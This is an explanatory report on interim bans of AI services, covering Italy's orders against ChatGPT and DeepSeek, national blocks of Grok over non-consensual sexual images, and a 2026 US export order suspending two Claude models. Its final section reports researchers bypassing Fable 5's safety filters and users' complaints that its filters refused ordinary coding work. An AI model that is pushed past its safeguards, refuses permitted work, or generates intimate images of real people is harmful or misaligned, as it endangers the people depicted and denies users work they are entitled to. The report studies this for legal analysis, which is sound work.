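OpenAI went to court to challenge the fine and the order to run a new campaign. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The campaign order had already been suspended automatically when OpenAI filed its claim. On 18 March 2026 the judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the entire November 2024 decision.

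In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the other nine. She therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the fine was too high.

The judge's reasoning starts from a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion. Under that opinion, when a company sets up its first EU establishment during an investigation, the case passes to that country's authority unless a final decision already exists. Ireland recognised OpenAI's establishment in February 2024 and the Garante did not decide until November, so she held that the Garante should have handed over the case.

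The Garante replied that the Board had meant only ongoing infringements, and that its own case concerned finished ones. The judge rejected this for several reasons:

- The Board had written that the problem arises "mainly" with ongoing infringements, which implies that it can also arise with others.
- A court would have to examine the substance of each infringement just to find out which authority was entitled to deal with it.
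- Splitting a case in this way could leave several authorities working on the same conduct, and the Garante had in fact sent only part of the file to Ireland.
- Other European authorities investigating OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

The judgment annulled the fine but not the emergency order of March 2023, so the interim ban on ChatGPT does not count as reversed. OpenAI had asked the court to annul only the later decision. The judge recounted the order as background and mentioned no challenge to it, and the only objection on record is OpenAI's letter asking the Garante to lift it. Her reasoning would not easily extend to the order either. OpenAI Ireland was six days old when the Garante issued it, and the Irish authority did not recognise the company until nearly eleven months later. The judge described even the later opening of the sanctions case, in January 2024, as lawful. Chiara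 adds that, on the Board's reading, a later change of establishment does not undo the legal basis of an authority's earlier steps.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the original complaints. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take them up. Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) argues that they may be left without an authority. A lead authority gets its powers from a company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI's conduct at launch was over before the company had an establishment in Ireland. The judge explained why Italy had lost authority over the case but not how Ireland could punish conduct that predated its own role. Her rule has the advantage of a clear cut-off date, which the Board had chosen partly to avoid leaving a case without an authority. If Ireland turns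 out to lack the power, the rule will have left these complaints with no authority to handle them.

Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice should decide the question. A single judge issued the judgment at first instance, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose operators refused to negotiate. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked what data the chatbot collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the next day, before the Garante had issued any order. DeepSeek's two operating companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January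 limited the processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect.

The order was still in force in March 2026, almost fourteen months later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). There is no sign that the Garante has lifted it since. In the Forum's view, the order has effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market, but it has not led to anything like the changes OpenAI made. DeepSeek denies that it is subject to the law, so it has little reason to negotiate over compliance.

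The Rome judgment gives DeepSeek a new option. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel because it has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga argue that if DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised before any authority reached a final decision, every later fine would be invalid. The standing Italian order would presumably also be in doubt, since it is provisional and belongs to an investigation that Italy would have to give up. Italy could then act only through the three-month urgency route.

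DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator in South Korea. The Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to the company on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend the app. New downloads stopped on the evening of 15 February. The website stayed open, and the commission advised people who already had the app not to enter personal information.

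During the suspension, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek stopped sending the questions on 10 April. On 24 April the commission published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek arrange for the questions already sent to be deleted. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. By then DeepSeek had a revised privacy policy in Korean but had done only part of what the commission wanted.

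Korea's measure was formally much weaker than Italy's, since it blocked only new users, but it produced more information and more changes. This may be partly because the commission offered DeepSeek a realistic way to return to the market. Italy had been equally willing to let OpenAI return, so the difference probably has more to do with DeepSeek's attitude to the two markets than with the authorities' methods.

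### Six other orders

The table lists six more cases, two of which have nothing to do with AI chatbots but test the urgency route.

| Authority and target | Start | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Replika (AI companion) | 2 February 2023 | Lifted on conditions, 22 June 2023 |
| Norway, Meta (targeted advertising) | 14 July 2023 | Made permanent across Europe, November 2023 |
| Spain, Worldcoin (iris scans) | 6 March 2024 | Lapsed in June 2024, after the company promised not to return that year |
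| Brazil, Meta (AI training) | 2 July 2024 | Lifted on conditions, 30 August 2024 |
| Ireland, X (training of Grok) | August 2024 | Made permanent for the data concerned, 4 September 2024 |
| Italy, Clothoff (fake nude images) | October 2025 | No lifting announced by the end of 2025 |

The Replika order came eight weeks before the one against ChatGPT and used the same power. The Garante was worried that the app had no age check and gave sexual replies to people who said they were children. It suspended the order after Replika's American owner, Luka, agreed to changes including an age gate. About two years later, in April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks were still deficient.

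Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts. Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais, because the company had told users too little, had made it hard to object and would have used children's posts. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The authority allowed the training after Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude under-18s' data.

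Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is Meta's lead authority, got the same plans paused without an order. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to hold off training on Europeans' public posts, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Meta started in May 2025, with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters to strip out identifying details. The Irish and Brazilian authorities both eventually allowed the training, after a delay of eleven months in Europe and two in Brazil.

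X had been training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and the Irish commission asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop it. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI company before. Within days, X agreed not to use posts it had gathered between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it made that promise permanent and the case ended. The promise did not cover other posts, and in April 2025 the commission opened a full inquiry into whether X may train on them.

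Clothoff turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The Garante ordered its operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data because anyone, including a child, could use the service on a picture of anyone, and it neither checked for consent nor labelled the results. Such an order is hard to enforce when the operator has no European office or assets and little reputation to protect.

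### The urgency route in use

Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used Article 66 against Meta's targeting of advertisements by people's behaviour. Ireland's regulator, the lead authority, had already found Meta's original legal basis unlawful. Meta had then relied on legitimate interest, but on 4 July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice cast serious doubt on that basis too. Ten days later the Norwegian authority issued a ban that applied from 4 August to 3 November, with a fine of one million kroner for each day Meta did not comply.

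Meta asked an Oslo court for an injunction against the ban and lost. The Norwegian authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision. On 27 October, a week before the Norwegian order was due to expire, the Board told Ireland to ban the practice on those legal bases throughout the European Economic Area. Ireland did so in November. Meta began asking European users to consent to targeted advertising or pay for a version without it.

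Spain's case was against Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that gives people cryptocurrency after scanning their irises. Worldcoin's lead data protection authority was in Bavaria, where its European subsidiary was based. After complaints that the company was scanning minors and not letting people withdraw consent, the Spanish authority ordered it to stop collecting data and to block what it had already gathered. Five days later, Spain's National Court refused to suspend the order, holding that the public interest outweighed the company's financial loss. On 4 June, two days before the three-month order expired, the authority announced that Worldcoin had promised not to resume in Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria reached a final decision. In its decision that December, the Bavarian authority ordered the company to delete some of its data and set up a proper deletion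 procedure.

Both orders survived a first challenge in court, and both authorities secured a successor only days before the order would have expired. A provider that expects the lead authority to stay passive can wait out the three months, so an urgency order is much more useful when the authority already knows who will take over. Norway had a Court of Justice ruling to support it and a Board willing to act, but an authority worried about a new AI product would usually have neither.

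### Are the orders theatre?

A sceptic can argue that the ChatGPT case was for show. The service was unavailable in Italy for four weeks, during which people there could look for a way round the block, and it came back with a longer privacy notice, some forms and an age question that a child could answer falsely. According to OpenAI's account in the final decision, the company had already made some changes before the order. It said it had started documenting its legal basis for training in January 2023, given users an online opt-out form in February and added legitimate interest to its privacy policy on 14 March. The Garante admitted in November 2024 that the problem of false statements about people was far from solved.

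The reply is strongest for people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had taken their data from the web without telling them, and since they were not customers, they could not put pressure on it by leaving. At its hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed that non-users had no way to object to training until the Garante stepped in. It also told the authority that measures it had added after the intervention had become part of how the company worked. The order clearly sped up some of OpenAI's changes and brought about others. Given what OpenAI had already begun, though, the Cross-Border Data Forum's essay goes too far in arguing that the company would have made none of them voluntarily.

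The Garante's final decision required no further changes to ChatGPT. The regulator explained that it had already imposed corrections in April 2023, so it ordered only the €15 million fine and the six-month campaign. The court annulled both, so OpenAI never had to pay and the campaign never ran. Large GDPR fines are often annulled or contested. PPC Land reports that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines that European authorities have announced since 2018. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court struck down a €746 million fine against Amazon. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but faulted how the regulator had set the penalty.

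However, interim orders do not always achieve more than final decisions. In the Norwegian case, the interim ban covered only Norway, while the final one covered some thirty countries. The order against ChatGPT led to changes because OpenAI wanted to return quickly and could satisfy the authority with changes it could make within weeks. DeepSeek did not want to return quickly to Italy, and the order there has kept its product off the app stores without improving it.

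The orders have also not settled the main legal question, whether companies have a legal basis for training AI on personal data from the web. The Garante's most far-reaching complaint in March 2023 was that OpenAI had none. By March 2026, the Garante was the only European authority that had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, and that decision had been overturned on jurisdictional grounds. The closest thing to a general answer came from the Irish commission's talks with Meta, which led it to ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. In December 2024, the Board replied that a company can rely on legitimate interest for AI training if it passes a case-by-case test of necessity and balance.

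## The national blocks on Grok in January 2026

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok after people on X had used its new image-editing feature on photographs of women and children. The data protection orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek bound the companies that ran the chatbots, but a network block requires internet and mobile operators to stop connecting customers to a service, which they can do without the company's help. Governments have long used such blocks against gambling and pornography sites.

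### Three blocks under content laws

All three governments acted under rules on unlawful online content, not an AI law, and none of them went to court first.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission | Department of Information and Communications Technology, through the National Telecommunications Commission |
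| Law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012; Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 |
| Block | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Days from the feature's launch | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Days from the start of the surge | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Access restored | 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Length in days | 22 | 12 | 5 |

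Indonesia's ministry can order a block itself. According to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*, it blocked Grok under a regulation on private operators of electronic systems, which include most websites and apps. The regulation makes operators responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems, so the ministry could act against Grok without pursuing the people who had misused it.

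The Malaysian regulator cited a legal provision that makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive material over a network. Its statement, quoted in The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026), called the block "preventive and proportionate" while legal and regulatory processes continued, which closely matches the usual definition of an interim ban.

In the Philippines, the department needed the telecommunications commission, which supervises the operators, to carry out the block. The department's secretary, Henry Aguda, asked the commission to block Grok within 24 hours, as Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reported. He invoked the cybercrime act. The law against child pornography was another ground, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*. The cybercrime act was a doubtful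 basis for a block, because the Supreme Court had struck down the clause that let the justice department block content on its own authority, in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014). The Grok block ended within five days, which left little time to challenge it in court.

### From the first notice to the last block

Malaysia gave X the most warning. Its regulator wrote to X and xAI on 3 January, the day after requests for Grok to undress people had peaked, and again on 8 January, demanding safeguards that would prevent unlawful images. X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users reporting bad content. The regulator judged this insufficient because the risk lay in the design of the tool. That objection was reasonable, since users can report an image only after somebody has made and posted it.

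On Thursday 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to the Reuters story reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*.

Indonesia blocked Grok two days later, before hearing X's explanation. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and asked X to explain promptly, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026). Malaysia's block took effect the next day. The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, later gave Parliament that date.

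On 14 January X announced stricter limits. It said the Grok account on X could no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, in any country. It also promised location-based restrictions on images that break local law.

The Philippines issued its order two days after that announcement. The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov’t moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks* reported that Aguda had said the government did not need to ask X's permission, or even notify it, because of the nature of the content. X got in touch once a ban looked likely. The department replied that it expected "concrete, enforceable actions—not just assurances", according to Inquirer's *Firm behind chatbot Grok reaches out to DICT amid possible ban*.

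The Philippine block cut off Grok's own website and app, but BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* found that Grok still worked inside X on the afternoon of the order. The abuse that had alarmed the government had happened mainly inside X.

A network operator can block Grok's own address, but it cannot single out requests to Grok on X. Those requests go to X's address over an encrypted connection, so they look the same to the operator as other X traffic. A government that wants to stop them has to block all of X or persuade X to switch Grok off for users in that country. The blocks therefore depended on X's cooperation more than it might appear, even leaving aside users who bypassed them by technical means.

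### What X promised and who checked

The Philippines settled fastest. On Monday 19 January Renato Paraiso, an undersecretary at the department, said that it could lift the ban once safeguards were in place, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*. It lifted the ban two days later, after xAI had promised to tighten its content controls and remove the features that allowed explicit and manipulated images. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the cybercrime centre and the telecommunications commission had led a technical assessment of Grok's image features. They had at most three working days to do it. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) gave only a safety pledge as the reason for the decision.

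In Malaysia, the ministry, the regulator and X's representatives met on 21 January. The regulator restored access two days later, giving as its reason that X "has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction on Grok* (2026).

Indonesia kept its block the longest. On 26 January Hafid told a parliamentary committee that the ministry was still waiting to be certain that Grok complied, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, also with conditions.

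All three governments therefore lifted their blocks conditionally, and none counts as reversed. Lifting a ban on a company's word is risky, though, and with xAI the risk was considerable. Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and compares that with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year.

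### Grok after the blocks

Grok went on producing such images, though the evidence does not show how many. Fontana and colleagues' sample begins on 19 February, 18 days after Indonesia restored access, and intimate images made without consent appear throughout it. The sample does not show what Grok would do for a user in Jakarta or Manila, where X may apply tighter local limits. But local limits only partly protect the people in the photographs, because someone in another country can still ask Grok to undress an Indonesian woman, and the result can appear on X for anyone to see.

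There is no sign that any of the three governments has blocked Grok again. The Philippine cybercrime centre promised strict oversight when it lifted the ban.

On 13 January, Malaysia's regulator also said it had appointed solicitors and would soon start legal proceedings against X and xAI, according to Bernama's *MCMC to Take Legal Action Against X* (2026). It argued that the companies had failed to enforce their own policies and that "liability cannot be disclaimed where systemic safeguards have failed". The Star's *MCMC to sue X over Grok misuse* (2026) reported that Fahmi compared the plan with earlier action against the messaging app Telegram.

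It is unclear whether the regulator ever filed the suit. It restored access ten days after announcing the suit, and no outcome has come to light. The regulator is willing to sue a large foreign platform. Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC's suit against Google over harmful YouTube content served on lawyers* (2026) reports two suits against Google in November, seeking RM600 million in total. The threat against X may have achieved its purpose once X agreed to a meeting, or the case may be moving slowly.

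Others have gone to court over Grok, in two cases that do not depend on a regulator's interim powers. A British member of parliament who is suing xAI over fake sexualised images of herself said in July that she wanted an order stopping Grok from making more of them (The Star, *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI seeks order to stop Grok*, 2026). On 23 November, two Democratic state attorneys general in the United States sued Musk's companies for avoiding safeguards in designing and launching the chatbot (The Star, *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

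### Britain: an investigation still open

Britain never blocked Grok, although a January commentary by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, said it had. On 12 January, two days after Indonesia blocked Grok, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating whether X had broken its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023.

Ofcom cannot block a service itself. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance it can ask a court to make internet providers cut off a site, or to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw. The court can make an interim order, but only if the order is proportionate and prevents significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom has reported no such application over Grok. Its other main sanction, a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide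 revenue, whichever is greater, requires a final decision.

The case has narrowed twice, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The act's main duties apply to services such as X, where people see other users' content, but do not always apply to a chatbot that answers one person in private. The British investigation therefore covers Grok inside X but not xAI's separate service, the reverse of the Philippine block.

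In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children to concentrate on illegal content, such as intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had found that accounts without age verification could access some age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom said the problem was not directly connected to the Grok reports.

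Ofcom has still not sent X the provisional notice that must come before a final decision. In *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the law firm CMS had expected the notice within a few months of January. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of 2026.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told members of parliament on 20 October that he had heard many complaints about a slow and legalistic regulator. He defended the need to establish facts, saying of what Grok had done that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know", according to the transcript of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Not knowing the facts is a fair reason for taking time over a fine, but a weaker reason for leaving a feature running, because an interim ban is meant for the period before the authority knows them. Cheshire also named X as a company that "has changed",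 but he did not tie this to Grok, and in May X had made separate promises to Ofcom about hate and terrorist content.

### The EU: proceedings since 26 January

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access to Grok. It is examining whether X met two duties under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X had to assess and reduce the risks that Grok brought to its platform. It also had to send the Commission a special risk report before adding any Grok function that would critically change those risks.

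The Commission was already looking into Grok when the December feature launched, but this did not prevent the surge. In September 2025 it had sent X questions that covered antisemitic posts Grok had written that summer, according to the fuller press release reprinted by IT-Online.

When the Commission opened the case, member states' authorities lost their own powers under the act over the same suspected breaches, as they do whenever it starts formal proceedings. The Commission said it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments. X had announced its worldwide limits twelve days earlier.

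The investigation was still undecided when Vergnolle published her analysis on 3 December 2026. She found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the act and that none of them mentioned Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way, though X could argue that Grok is a separate product. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X was in breach before anyone used the December feature. She argues more broadly that Europe needed to enforce its existing rules more than it needed its new ban on "nudification" tools.

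In July 2026, the European Commission accepted a plan from X in a separate case, following the fine of December 2025. The plan, described in the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), covers advertising records and researchers' access to data but does not deal with Grok's images.

### Did the blocks change Grok?

No block caused X's first restriction, which came two days before the first block. Malaysia's notice of 3 January may have contributed, but by 8 January governments and regulators from Europe to Asia had also condemned the images, and some had opened inquiries.

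The limits of 14 January are harder to explain. In the four days before them, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Malaysia had announced its lawsuit and Ofcom had opened its case. California began an inquiry at about the same time. X applied the editing limit everywhere, although it could have applied it only in Indonesia and Malaysia if it just wanted the blocks lifted, which suggests that it was responding to wider pressure. It promised location-based restrictions in response to particular national laws, but these included Britain's as well as Indonesia's. The two blocks most likely hastened changes that X would have made soon anyway, though nobody outside the company can say by how many days.

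The case for the Philippine block is the weakest. It came after the worldwide limits, and xAI's pledge to get it lifted was close to what X had already announced. Aguda himself had said that Grok had a limited footprint in the country. The Manila Standard opinion piece *PH's AI ban* (2026) called the episode a farce and accused the government of both overreach and surrender. The timing supports the charge that the government won little, but the charge of overreach is weaker, since the block lasted five days and left X itself running.

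The blocks may have done more to get the company's attention. When Reuters asked xAI about Indonesia's block, it received an apparently automated reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". Eleven days later, X's representatives met the ministry in Malaysia. But this effect is easy to overstate, because X had answered the Malaysian regulator's letters before the block, and Ofcom, which had blocked nothing, had a reply from X by 9 January. The worldwide limits of 14 January applied equally to users in Britain and the EU, whose governments had not blocked Grok.

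## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two Claude models offline worldwide with a letter to their maker, Anthropic, whereas Indonesia could block Grok only for users in Indonesia. The department relied on export-control law, which limits what American companies may send abroad. The ban lasted 18 days, and the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained a copy.

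### The order by date

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

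The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. The company cut off every user of both models within hours and left its other models running. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for another two weeks.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the first letter, sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (count from Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The model with fewer filters came back first, presumably because Commerce knew exactly who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

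Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In substance, Commerce lifted the ban conditionally, so the case does not count as a reversal, although "withdrawn" suggests that the department had changed its mind about the danger. Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, and by then Anthropic had changed Fable 5's filters and promised closer cooperation.

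### A licence requirement by letter

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, can avoid the delay of public rulemaking by sending a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once and binds only that company.

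The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The bureau does not publish the letters, and they often precede a public rule.

The letter to Anthropic went much further, requiring the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The term covers everyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

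The letter did not bar Americans from using either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the letter gave it no time to build one, so it shut out everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but a company facing criminal penalties on a Friday evening had few safe alternatives. The second letter avoided the need for nationality checks by exempting whole organisations, including their foreign staff.

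Lutnick wrote that the licence requirement applied "until further notice". He explained how to apply for a licence but gave no reason for the restriction and no criteria for lifting it. Italy's order against ChatGPT also had no end date, but it included the reasons for the restriction, and conditions for lifting it followed within two weeks.

### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the order followed a report from researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They worked for Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

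*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model. He said Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

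Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

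Anthropic said the bypass mattered little because of how its filters work. The filters are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a trick can get past the filters and still reach only harmless material. Anthropic said the Amazon technique fell within this margin. It distinguishes such cases from a "universal" bypass, which would open up a whole class of dangerous abilities and which nobody had found in Fable 5.

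The accounts conflict on whether the software flaws were new and whether Anthropic refused to act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports of a method that gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic wrote that the flaws in the demonstration were already known. Neither of the company's two posts mentions a request to fix the flaw or pull the model, but Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

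Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the flaw was. It named the weaker models it had tested, several of which are public, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. It also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce acted against models whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

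The government could still argue that the weakness of the filters mattered more than what this one bypass produced. Only the filters kept the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, and a partner had got past them almost immediately. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass, and an authority that waited for one would be acting after the harm had become possible. However, this argument applies to any company with a comparable model, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

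### What changed during the ban

The main change to the product was a new filter, which Anthropic trained with government input to catch the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the filter succeeds against that technique over 99 per cent of the time, but this is little evidence of how it would do against a new one. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

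The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had complained before the ban that Fable 5 refused too much. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, the ban made the product somewhat worse for programmers and barely improved safety.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test them before release. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick cited a promise of this kind in his second letter and wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

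Anthropic had already worked with the US government on testing for nearly two years. Before Fable 5 launched, government bodies, outside firms and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way around them, so more testing of the same kind might not have prevented the dispute.

A more useful product of the episode may be a proposed scale for rating bypasses, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

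- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first criterion. The scale needs outside scrutiny because it was written by the companies it would be used to judge. But no government had a published standard in June, and an agreed standard would make it harder to stop a product over a trivial flaw or to ignore a serious one.

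The order may have influenced other companies. On 26 June another AI developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request and called the arrangement a "short-term step", Mayer Brown reports.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds require that Anthropic was exporting something, and lawyers have considered three possibilities for what the export was.

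The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Rozenshtein considers them the best fit, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

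A model's answers could also count as controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which could include instructions that help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two objections. First, the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build. Second, the answers did not exist yet, and the bureau has long held that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

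The remaining theory is that access itself counts as an export, and the letter could cover ordinary customers only on that theory. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable 5 user gets replies to questions without seeing the weights, design or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, the bureau took the view that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as showing that lawmakers thought the government lacked this power.

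Commerce's best answer is that access to a model gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

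Even if access counts as an export, the military intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing that hostile intelligence services could use them, but it finds no precedent for requiring a licence on that basis for a customer in, say, Canada.

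Legion LegalTech, an American customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to strike down, and no ruling on the export question is on record. Legion had the stronger argument about remote access under the existing rules. But an authority can get what it wants from an interim ban before a judge considers it, as Commerce did here in 18 days.

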